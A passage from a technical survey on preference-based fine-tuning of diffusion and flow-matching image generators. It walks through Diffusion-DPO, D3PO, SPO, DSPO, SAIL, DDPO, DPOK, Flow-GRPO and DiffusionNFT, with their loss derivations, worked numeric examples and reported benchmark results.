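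Diffusion-DPO compares whole denoising paths, from $x_T$ down to $x_0$, instead of finished images. The probability of a path is a product of Gaussian terms, one per step, so the log-ratio becomes a sum over steps. But the loss then averages over all the paths the generator might have taken to a given image, and sampling those is also intractable. Wallace and colleagues replaced them with paths easily made by adding noise to the finished image, as in ordinary diffusion training.

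A sum over $T$ steps is $T$ times an average over steps, and this average still sits inside the function $-\log\sigma$. That function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, moving the average outside can only make the loss larger. Training can minimise this upper bound by drawing one random step for each pair. Finally, because every step is Gaussian, its log-ratio reduces to a difference between squared errors in predicting noise. Define

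$$d(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

This is negative when the generator denoises $x$ better than the reference model does, and positive when it denoises $x$ worse. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(-s\,[\,d(x_w) - d(x_l)\,]\big)$$

The scale $s$ combines β, the number of steps and a weight for each step, which most implementations hold constant, according to Kang and colleagues. Each update adds noise to both images, runs both networks on each, and backpropagates through the generator's two predictions. It involves no sampling or scorer. Flow matching models can use the same loss with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

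The scale has to be large because the errors change very little. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of 2000, with errors averaged over all values in the latent. At the start of training, the generator and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then lowers the winner's error by 0.0002 and raises the loser's by 0.0001, the margin becomes $2000 \times 0.0003 = 0.6$, the modelled probability of the recorded choice rises to $\sigma(0.6) = 0.65$, and the loss falls to 0.44.

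Diffusion-DPO can make a generator follow prompts more accurately. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues tested SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, on GenEval, which checks images for the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's overall score from 53.4% to 59.6% and its counting accuracy from 39.1% to 46.6%. But training on more than 800,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic took a lot of compute, which Liang and colleagues put at 384 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4,800 for SDXL.

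### Each denoising step as an action

In Yang and colleagues' method, D3PO, the generator instead makes its own pairs of images for people to choose between, so the exact path to each image is available for training. Applying DPO to a complete path of 20 to 50 steps would mean storing about 6 GB of gradients for each step, or more than 100 GB in total by their estimate. So, like Black and colleagues, they treated each denoising step as an action and trained on one step at a time.

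In this scheme, the state $s$ consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action $a$ is the slightly cleaner image that the generator draws next. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the final reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing optimally. The DPO derivation then goes through with $Q^*$ in place of $r$:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s)$$

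Here $\pi$ is the distribution of a single denoising step. The D3PO loss is the DPO loss with these step probabilities in place of image probabilities.

Yang and colleagues leave out the normalising term $\beta\log Z(s)$. This doesn't affect the loss at the first step, because both images start from the same noise and their terms cancel. At later steps the two images' states differ, so the terms may not be equal. D3PO's loss at those steps is therefore an approximation, even if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

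It also needs labels for those steps. People can judge a finished image but not a half-denoised one, so D3PO assumes that every step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the other. Yang and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that credit every move of a won game. With 20 steps, one comparison yields 20 training examples.

Researchers first tested D3PO without human judgment, labelling pairs by file size or by an automatic aesthetic score. D3PO received only the order of each pair, yet it did almost as well as reinforcement learning methods that used the actual values. The researchers then tried problems with no automatic scorer. They generated images for the prompt "1 hand" and marked the deformed ones, and the share of normal hands rose markedly over five rounds of 1,000 images. For prompt alignment, 16 people compared pairs for 4,000 prompts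 in each of ten rounds. Five other raters then judged images from four models on 300 new prompts. They favoured D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a method that weights training images by a reward model, 14.7% for the original generator and 11% for a generator trained only on the preferred images. This is the strongest result for training purely on human preference pairs, since people both supplied the labels and judged the outcome, but the comparison included no generator trained by reinforcement learning.

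### A growing margin and a worsening winner

In the worked example, the winner's error fell by 0.0002, the loser's rose by 0.0001, and the loss was 0.44. If the winner's error instead rises by 0.0002 and the loser's by 0.0005, the margin is $2000 \times (0.0005 - 0.0002) = 0.6$. The loss is still 0.44, even though the generator has become worse at modelling the image that people chose, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

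In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and found that the margin between winners and losers grew as intended, but the errors on both went up. PickScore and HPSv2 scores rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

Winner and loser share all the network's parameters, so a change that damages the prediction for one often damages it for the other. Fu and colleagues worked out how much of this damage an update can tolerate. Let $L_w$ and $L_l$ be the two errors relative to the reference model, and give the loser's gradient a weight λ, where ordinary DPO corresponds to λ = 1. (The logistic function multiplies both gradients by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the direction.) An update with learning rate η is

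$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(\nabla L_w - \lambda\nabla L_l)$$

and to first order it changes the winner's error by

$$\Delta L_w \approx -\eta\,\big(\|\nabla L_w\|^2 - \lambda\,\nabla L_w\cdot\nabla L_l\big)$$

If the dot product is zero or negative, pushing the loser away can't hurt the winner. If it is positive, the winner's error stays level or falls only when

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|\nabla L_w\|^2}{\nabla L_w\cdot\nabla L_l}$$

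For a network with two parameters and gradients $\nabla L_w = (1, 0)$ and $\nabla L_l = (2, 1)$, the dot product is 2 and the limit on λ is 0.5. With λ = 1, the winner's error rises by $-\eta(1 - 2) = \eta$. With λ = 0.5, the winner's error stays the same while the loser's error still increases.

Computing this limit from the full parameter gradients made training 72% slower. Diffusion-SDPO instead uses gradients with respect to the network's output, which are already available, multiplies the limit by $1-\mu$ as a safety margin, and caps the result at 1. This adds almost no training time, but it weakens the guarantee. The formula was already valid only for small steps, and now it also relies on $\mu$ to compensate for the difference between output and parameter gradients.

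With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score was 0.17 after Diffusion-DPO and 0.62 with the safeguard added. The safeguarded model's image scored higher on 78.6% of prompts under HPSv2 and on 66.1% under PickScore. On SDXL the gain in ImageReward was far smaller, from 1.016 to 1.033. Ordinary DPO raised the HPSv2 score of Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, only from 0.2986 to 0.2997, while DPO with the safeguard raised it to 0.3082. All these scores come from automatic metrics, not human raters.

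A much simpler method, ordinary fine-tuning on the winners alone with the usual denoising loss, explains part of the improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Fu and colleagues' own comparison, it reached 0.66 in ImageReward, slightly above the safeguarded model. They set μ = 0.9 for this generator, which cuts the loser's permitted weight to a tenth of the calculated limit, so much of the benefit may come from nearly ignoring the losers. On SDXL, training on winners alone lowered ImageReward from 0.90 to 0.85, so the contrast with losers helped there.

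In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues found that the probability of losing images rose above the reference model's level during D3PO training, under three different reward signals. Fu and colleagues had instead seen both images in a pair become less likely. Either outcome can lower the loss as long as the gap between winner and loser widens. Wu and colleagues worry that making losing images more probable will lead a generator to produce more of the violent or distorted images that people rejected. Their method, RDPO, adds a penalty that applies only when a losing image has become more probable than it was under the reference model. Adding this penalty to D3PO raised the aesthetic score from 6.46 to 7.33 and ImageReward from 0.95 to 1.14 on prompts about animals, but too large a penalty made the generator collapse.

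### One label for every step

Diffusion-DPO and D3PO copy the label on the finished image to every step that led to it. Liang and colleagues object that the label is often wrong for a particular step. They show two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People would choose the one with a recognisable cat and dog in the right arrangement, even though the cat's leg has merged with the dog's body and the other image has better details. Copying the label to the late steps, where details form, teaches the generator to prefer the merged leg. The two images also differ so much in layout that subtler differences are hard to learn from.

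Step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) creates new preference pairs at each denoising step. From one noisy image $x_t$, the generator draws four candidates for $x_{t-1}$. A step-aware preference model scores them, and the best and worst become the winner and loser in a DPO loss. The next step starts from one of the four, chosen at random. Since all the candidates come from the same noisy image, they differ mostly in detail, and the normalising constant that D3PO neglects cancels exactly.

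Ten people compared SPO with Diffusion-DPO on 300 pairs of SDXL images. Overall, they preferred SPO's image in 52.8% of cases and Diffusion-DPO's in 27.1%, and the rest were ties. For visual appeal, the figures were 58.3% and 22.5%. On prompt alignment, 42% of the comparisons were ties, and SPO's GenEval score was 55.2%, against 59.6% for Diffusion-DPO. This fits SPO's design, because candidates that share a layout provide little training signal about layout. Training SDXL and the preference model for SPO took about 5% of the GPU time that Diffusion-DPO needed.

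SPO, however, gives up much of the original position because it depends on a separate scorer, which Liang and colleagues made by fine-tuning PickScore on noisy images. They added the same noise to both images of a human-labelled pair and assumed that the order stayed the same, so the scorer still relies on copied labels. The assumption fails at high noise. Applying SPO to all steps lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 20.5 to 19.8, while leaving out the noisiest quarter raised it to 21.4. Liang and colleagues also say that SPO can't train flow matching models because their usual sampler has no randomness, although the method Liu and colleagues developed for Flow-GRPO can add some.

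Wu and colleagues criticise how such scorers assign credit. To rate a noisy image, a common method predicts the finished image from it and scores the prediction. They point out that this score reflects every step so far, and argue that the credit for one step should be the change in expected reward it produces. With this change as the step reward, RDPO without its penalty reached an aesthetic score of 7.28 on animal prompts, compared with 6.96 for the closest earlier method and 5.79 for the original generator.

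The source of that gain is unclear. RDPO draws both candidates from the same noisy image, so the expected reward before the step is the same for both, and subtracting it shouldn't change which one wins. The evaluation also favours the method, because training and testing used the same scorers. When Wu and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and tested with the aesthetic scorer, the score dropped from 5.61 to 5.34.

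Xu and colleagues try to meet the objection without a reward model. Their method, ToPO, keeps the human label but varies how strongly it applies to each image region and denoising step. If one picture of a robot wins because the number 42 on its chest is legible, most of the update should go to the chest and to the steps at which digits take shape. To find such places, ToPO adds identical noise to both images at four noise levels and has the frozen reference model denoise them. It gives the update more weight where the model's errors on the two images differ most. Because this alone would also highlight irrelevant background differences, ToPO favours the regions that the prompt describes, which it finds using the reference model's attention maps between prompt words and image regions.

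In a blind study with 16 people and SDXL images for 300 prompts, raters chose ToPO over Diffusion-DPO 63.3% of the time overall, 70.7% for visual appeal and 65.3% for faithfulness to the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO had an ImageReward score of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for the released Diffusion-DPO model, but ToPO started from a generator already fine-tuned on preferred images, which scored 0.64 on its own. Randomly shuffling the weights lowered ToPO's score to 0.74, and making them uniform lowered it to 0.77. Where the weights are placed therefore seems to matter, but by much less than the gap between 0.81 and 0.25 suggests, and each of these controls was a single run.

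### A loss unlike the one used in pretraining

In *DSPO*, Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025) trace Diffusion-DPO's weaknesses to its origin in language models. Diffusion models are pretrained to predict noise, which is equivalent, up to scaling, to learning the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. This direction is called the score function and is unrelated to a reward model's score. Fine-tuning with a logistic loss on pairs is a different task, and for diffusion models that loss is only an estimate of the original DPO loss.

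DSPO instead states the preference as a new target for noise prediction. Zhu and colleagues add to the ordinary score function the direction in which a noisy image becomes more likely to beat the loser, and use the implicit reward to calculate that likelihood. After some simplification, their loss for the winner is

$$\big\|\,(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon) - \beta k\,(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\big\|^2, \qquad k = 1 - \sigma\big(r_w - r_l\big)$$

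where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two noisy images. If the generator already ranks the pair correctly with confidence, $k$ is near zero and the formula is the ordinary denoising loss on the winner. Otherwise the target moves past the true noise, away from the reference model's guess. Suppose that for one pixel the true noise is 1.0, the reference model predicts 0.8 and $\beta k$ is 0.2. The loss is zero at a prediction of 1.05, since $1.05 - 1.0 = 0.2 \times (1.05 - 0.8)$. The loser only influences $k$, so nothing in the formula directly rewards a bad prediction for it. That may be why Fu and colleagues gained so little by adding their safeguard to DSPO: automatic scorers preferred the safeguarded version only 52% of the time on average.

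Zhu and colleagues compared the trained model's images with the original generator's on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each scorer rated the trained model's image higher. The "Aesthetic" scorer does not use the prompt. MaPO is a training method that works without a reference model.

| Generator | Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
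|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Winners only | 70.2 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 71.6 | 70.2 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DSPO | 73.6 | 84.8 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| SDXL | Winners only | 20.8 | 40.6 | 23.2 | 34.4 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 75.2 | 76.2 | 54.1 | 65.2 |
| SDXL | MaPO | 54.4 | 69.6 | 68.2 | 61.4 |
| SDXL | DSPO | 74.0 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 68.6 |

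On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSPO is far ahead of Diffusion-DPO on three of the four scorers but barely ahead of training on winners alone. This supports Zhu and colleagues' view that the pretraining loss works well for fine-tuning, but it also means that little of the gain can be attributed to the preference term. On SDXL, they had to replace the score function of the data with that of the reference model, because the images in Pick-a-Pic were worse than what SDXL could already make. This version beats Diffusion-DPO by at most four points and is slightly behind it on PickScore.

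### Fixed, moving and absent reference models

In DPO, the frozen copy of the generator limits how far training can go and takes up memory and computing time. MaPO, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use one. According to He and colleagues, it maximises both the margin between winners and losers and the absolute likelihood of the winners. The likelihood term addresses the problem of the worsening winner, because the loss no longer depends on the margin alone. Fu and colleagues measured 162 seconds per training step and 53.8 GB of peak memory with MaPO, compared with 183 seconds and 57.0 GB with Diffusion-DPO.

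The saving is modest, and the results are mixed. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues found that MaPO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward (0.33 against 0.17). On SDXL, as the table shows, MaPO did better on the aesthetic scorer and worse on the other three.

Kang and colleagues suspected that Diffusion-DPO stays too close to the original generator to find better solutions, so they replaced the reference model with the current generator every 16, 32 or 64 training steps. Each replacement removes the generator's advantage over the reference, so the generator has to change further to reduce the loss. Without a limit on these replacements, the margin kept growing, the prediction errors grew with it, and the images deteriorated. To prevent this, they estimated the KL divergence between the current reference model and the original generator, and stopped replacing the reference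 once the estimate passed a threshold (0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.002 for SDXL).

They also train more often, and with greater weight, on the early, noisy steps, where the implicit reward picks the winner less reliably. Liang and colleagues got better results by leaving out the noisiest steps, but they used a different kind of pair. Layout takes shape in the early steps, and two independently generated images can differ in layout, whereas SPO's candidates branch from a single noisy image and at that stage hardly differ in anything a scorer could recognise.

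With both changes, Kang and colleagues' model scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on 67% of Pick-a-Pic prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 61% for SDXL, averaged over five automatic scorers. Compared with a model trained only on the winning images, the average for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 56%. That average depends largely on PickScore, at 72%, while results on HPSv2 and the aesthetic scorer were close to even. Both PickScore and the generator were trained on Pick-a-Pic.

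### Pairs that go out of date

A fixed dataset contains images from the generators available when it was collected. Even the winning images in Pick-a-Pic were worse than SDXL's own, which explains why fine-tuning SDXL on them did so much damage. Diffusion-DPO works better because it learns from the difference between the images in each pair, but it still trains the generator on images unlike the ones the generator now makes.

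SAIL, a method from He and colleagues, has the generator label its own new images. The generator first trains with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, about 6% of the 851,293 in the full dataset. It then makes eight images for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts, and SAIL ranks each set of eight by implicit reward. To estimate this reward, SAIL adds noise to each image and compares the current generator's prediction error with the original generator's, averaged over ten random draws. The further the current generator's error falls below the original's, the higher the reward. The best and worst of the eight form a new pair, and DPO training continues on a mixture of new and human-labelled pairs. The cycle runs three times for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and twice for SDXL.

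| Generator | Training | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.8 million | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SAIL, human pairs only | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SAIL, after three cycles | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.8 million | 22.59 | 0.934 | 6.02 | 27.27 |
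| SDXL | SAIL, after two cycles | 50,000 | 22.51 | 0.984 | 6.16 | 27.32 |

In these figures from He and colleagues, for Pick-a-Pic validation prompts, SAIL does slightly better than Diffusion-DPO on every measure except PickScore. Self-labelling also helped a Stable Diffusion 1.5 generator that had already trained on all the human pairs, raising its ImageReward score from 0.206 to 0.430 in two cycles. The experiment had no human raters.

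SAIL adds new images during training but no new human judgments. Every new label extrapolates from the original 50,000 human choices, so if newer images differ in ways that those people never had to judge, the labels are only the generator's guesses. The original human pairs also proved necessary in later training. When He and colleagues left them out of the second cycle, PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 instead of rising to 20.95, and the generator became less accurate at ranking images. The generator was exploiting its own implicit reward, which climbed to inflated values while images made from different starting noise began to look alike.

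## The case for reinforcement learning with a black-box score

SAIL's generator labelled its own new images, with nothing outside it to correct the labels. Reinforcement learning also trains on newly generated images, but a separate scorer judges them. Supporters point out that training needs only the value of the score, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number, such as a reward model fitted to clicks, an object counter or a vision-language model accessed through a company's API. They also argue that new images show the generator's current mistakes, whereas a fixed dataset contains those of older generators.

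People can't provide these scores because there are too many images. A typical set-up makes 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 images, in a single round of sampling, and training takes many rounds. Human preference pairs therefore affect training only through a reward model fitted to them beforehand.

### Weighting images by their reward

The simplest method keeps the ordinary denoising loss and changes how much each image counts. In reward-weighted regression, the generator makes a batch of images, a scorer rates them, and the generator then trains on its own images with the weights

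$$w(c,x_0) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{r(c,x_0)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. At β = 1, two images with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. These are the proportions in which the ideal generator would make them if the reference model made both equally often. A cruder version sets a threshold, trains equally on every image above it and throws the others away.

Training would lead to that ideal generator if it maximised the log-probability of the weighted images. But a diffusion model's log-probability is intractable, so training uses the denoising loss, which comes from a bound on it. Black and colleagues conclude that reward-weighted regression has no proper theoretical justification for diffusion models and maximises the reward only very approximately. The weights are also never negative, so training still moves the generator towards the image that scored 0.4,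 just less strongly than towards the better one.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black and colleagues avoided the approximation with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which, like D3PO, treats each denoising step as an action with an exact Gaussian probability. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the scorer rates the finished image.

To raise the expected reward, training needs its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, and the log of a product is a sum of logs,

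$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \int r(c,x_0)\,\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{0:T} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. The reward appears only as a number that multiplies the rest of the expression, so it does not need to be differentiable. The sum covers the steps the sampler took, so averaging over a batch of sampled images estimates the gradient.

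For a Gaussian step $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t z$, each term in the sum equals $(z/\sigma_t)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta$. The update shifts the mean towards the noise that the sampler added, or away from it if the reward is negative, and the shift is proportional to the size of the reward.

The policy gradient works even when the reward is flat almost everywhere. For example, the object detector that gives a picture 0.75 for three cups and 1 for four might register the fourth cup only when one pixel value exceeds 0.6. If the step draws that value with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it exceeds 0.6 in 16% of draws, and the average reward is 0.790. Raising the mean to 0.51 increases these figures to 18% and 0.796. Although the reward for a single image jumps, the average over many draws rises smoothly with the mean, and the policy gradient estimates the slope. For a smooth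 reward, this slope equals the reward's own derivative averaged over the noise. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to show that a policy gradient estimates the gradient that backpropagation computes, but with more variance.

Raw rewards are poor multipliers because PickScore gives most pictures a score above 20, so training would make almost every sampled image more likely. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is also arbitrary for each prompt. Black and colleagues therefore subtract the prompt's running average reward and divide by its running standard deviation. This gives the advantage $A$, which is positive for images that are better than usual for that prompt and negative for the rest. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because the average of $\nabla\log p$ over the generator's own samples is zero.

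The estimator is valid only for images made with the current parameters, so each batch allows just one update. To get more out of a batch, DDPO corrects for the parameters having changed since sampling, using the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the generator that made the images. These importance weights become unreliable when the two generators differ too much. DDPO borrows a safeguard from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and maximises

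$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

For an image with a positive advantage, this expression stops growing once $\rho_t$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, so the step no longer contributes to the update. For a negative advantage, the same happens when $\rho_t$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Black and colleagues had to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, far lower than is usual in other reinforcement-learning tasks. They generated 256 images per round and used them for four updates.

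On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on three tasks, for the same number of scored images. Two tasks were to make the image's compressed file as small or as large as possible, with prompts drawn from 398 kinds of animal. The third was to raise an aesthetic score, with prompts drawn from 45 common animals. Importance weights gave DDPO a slight further advantage, probably because they allowed more updates. DDPO also trained on more recently generated images, since reward-weighted regression collected 10,000 per round. Collecting smaller batches more often helped reward-weighted regression up to a point, but its rewards stayed below DDPO's.

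These results helped establish policy gradients for image generators, though both the generator and the rival method are now outdated. The experiments also used no preference pairs, since the aesthetic scorer was trained on 176,000 ratings of single images and the file sizes came from a compression program.

A further experiment based the reward on a vision-language model's descriptions of the images, and it showed a limit to the claim that any score can serve as a reward. The original generator never managed "a dolphin riding a bike". If every attempt at a prompt fails equally, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. Its dolphin pictures improved only because it was learning from other animals and activities at the same time, although its pictures also drifted towards a cartoon style.

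### Human preferences and a KL penalty

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed much the same policy gradient and applied it to ImageReward, a score fitted to human comparisons. They also added the usual KL penalty, summed over the denoising steps and measured on images from the current generator.

To test the benefit of fresh images, Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with a form of reward-weighted training on 20,000 images generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. DPOK used the same number of images but generated them during training. Both methods used a KL penalty and trained a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park". DPOK's models had higher ImageReward scores on all four. Eight raters compared sets of four images and consistently preferred DPOK's for matching the prompt and for image quality. Training on the fixed images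 often produced oversaturated colours.

Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to which images each method scores. The fixed dataset contains only images the original generator could make, so training on it can at best imitate the better ones. DPOK scores new images as the generator changes, which lets the generator move further from the original. DPOK therefore also relies on the reward model to score images unlike those at the start of training.

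Training on many prompts at once was harder and needed more tuning. With 183 prompts from DrawBench, a varied benchmark, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score barely changed (5.31 to 5.35).

The evidence for the penalty is mixed. Fan and colleagues found that removing it led to oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Black and colleagues, however, trained one DDPO model on DPOK's four prompts without a penalty and exceeded all of DPOK's published scores using the same number of scored images, 20,000. But by 25,000 images, the aesthetic score for the wolf prompt had begun to fall, even as ImageReward kept rising. The penalty may help more with extending training safely than with reaching a high score.

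### Making flow matching random

DDPO and DPOK depend on the noise that a diffusion sampler adds at every step, but a flow matching model's usual sampler adds none. It always moves from a given $x_t$ to the same next image, so training has no alternatives to make more or less probable. The starting noise varies, but the generator's parameters don't affect it.

Liu and colleagues solved this in Flow-GRPO by turning the sampler's ordinary differential equation into a stochastic one. Simply adding noise would leave the images too noisy at every later step, so each step must also remove some. The new step is

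$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\,v_\theta - \Delta t\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

The first two terms are the ordinary step. The quantity $\hat{x}_1$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and it equals $x_1$ if the velocity is exactly $x_1 - x_0$. The third term removes a little of this estimated noise, and the last term replaces it with fresh noise $\epsilon$.

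In an earlier example, a step of 0.25 at $t = 0.5$ with a velocity of 0.8 took a pixel from 0.5 to 0.3. The estimated noise is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. With $\sigma_t = 0.7$, the correction is $0.25 \times 0.49 \times 0.9 = 0.11$, which lowers 0.3 to 0.19. The next value is now drawn from a Gaussian with a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of $0.7 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.35$, which gives the step an exact probability, as in DDPO.

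Liu and colleagues chose the correction by writing down how the density of images changes over time under each equation. Noise spreads the density out, and the correction exactly cancels this by moving points back towards denser regions. Individual images take different paths, but the distribution of images at each noise level (the marginal distribution) stays the same. This is exact only for infinitely small steps and a perfect network. In practice, images made in 40 steps with noise looked as good as those made in 40 steps without it.

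Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and found that training was slow at $a = 0.1$ and fastest at about 0.7. Much larger values ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

### Comparing images in a group

The other half of the name comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek had developed for language models. PPO normally trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO instead makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt and compares each image with the others:

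$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for four cups and a group of four images earns rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24 and assigns each image's advantage to all of its denoising steps. It maximises DDPO's clipped expression minus a KL penalty. For each step, this penalty is the squared distance between the two generators' means divided by twice the variance. Flow-GRPO's main algorithmic change from DDPO is that it computes the baseline from the current group, so it needs no history for each prompt.

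Sampling takes up much of the training time. Liu and colleagues therefore made training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which they kept for testing. Images made in 10 noisy steps had blurred details and shifted colours, but all the images in a group shared these flaws, so their ranking still showed which were better. Training was more than four times as fast and reached the same final reward. Reducing the number of steps to five brought no consistent further gain.

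The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow matching model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained separately for each task.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, counts, colours and positions (GenEval) | Object detector and fixed rules | 63% | 95% |
| Text in the image | Text recognition and spelling errors | 59% | 92% |
| Human preference | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

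The two most impressive results, on text rendering and GenEval, don't involve human preferences. For text, the reward is one minus the ratio of wrong letters to the length of the requested text, so a sign that reads "COFEE" instead of "COFFEE" scores 5/6, or 0.83. Because such rewards have no useful derivative, they give the best support for the claim that reward values alone are enough. On GenEval, accuracy rose from 24% to 99% on positions and from 50% to 95% on counting. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84% overall.

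The same GenEval program provides both the reward and the test score, so the generator might have learned only to satisfy that program on familiar prompts. Liu and colleagues checked this by training on 60 kinds of object and testing on 20 others, where accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. When a generator was trained on prompts with two to four objects, its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%. It evidently learned something about counting and placement that carries over to new prompts, though less reliably for larger numbers.

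Of the three rewards, only PickScore was based on people's pairwise choices. Its Bradley–Terry formula predicts from a gain of 1.59 that people would choose the trained generator's image over the original's about 83% of the time. However, the generator was trained to raise this score, and the experiment didn't test the prediction with human raters. Liu and colleagues did find higher scores from ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which were not used in training, and they report that the KL penalty kept the generator from converging on a single style.

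### Good and bad images in the ordinary loss

Policy gradients require a sampler that adds noise, and training has to keep every intermediate image to calculate the step probabilities. The DiffusionNFT method of Zheng and colleagues needs only finished images and their rewards. It uses the ordinary flow matching loss but, unlike reward-weighted regression, also learns from bad images.

The method first converts each reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image in its group. It treats $r$ as the probability that the image is good. With $v$ for the true velocity and $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the prediction of the generator that made the images, the loss is

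$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\|v_\theta^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v_\theta^{-} - v\|^2$$

$$v_\theta^{+} = (1-b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^{-} = (1+b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} - b\,v_\theta$$

The constant $b$ controls how far the generator moves from its old prediction. At $b = 1$, $v_\theta^{+}$ is the network's prediction, and $v_\theta^{-}$ is the reflection of that prediction about the old one. Suppose the old prediction for a pixel is 0.8 and the true velocity is 1.0. If the image is certainly good, the loss is zero when the network predicts 1.0. If it is certainly bad, the loss is zero when the reflection is 1.0, which happens when the network predicts 0.6. The prediction moves by 0.2 in both cases, towards the true velocity for a good image and away from it for a bad one. For an average image the two effects cancel, and the best prediction stays at 0.8.

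Over many images, the best prediction is

$$v_\theta^{*} = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2r-1)(v - v_{\mathrm{old}})\mid x_t\big]$$

which is a form that Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MeanFlowNFT*, use to extend the method to faster generators. The factor $2r-1$ runs from −1 to 1 and plays the part of the advantage. Diffusion-DPO can always lower its loss by making the loser's error larger, but here a bad image has a definite target at a limited distance. No step probability appears anywhere, so any sampler can make the images, including deterministic ones.

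When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which lets the generator learn from bad images, rewards collapsed almost at once. They also found that the generator that makes the images shouldn't follow the one in training too closely. Copying over the newly trained parameters after every round gave fast early progress and then a collapse, so they blend the two sets of parameters and slow the blending as training continues.

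### The claim of 25 times the efficiency

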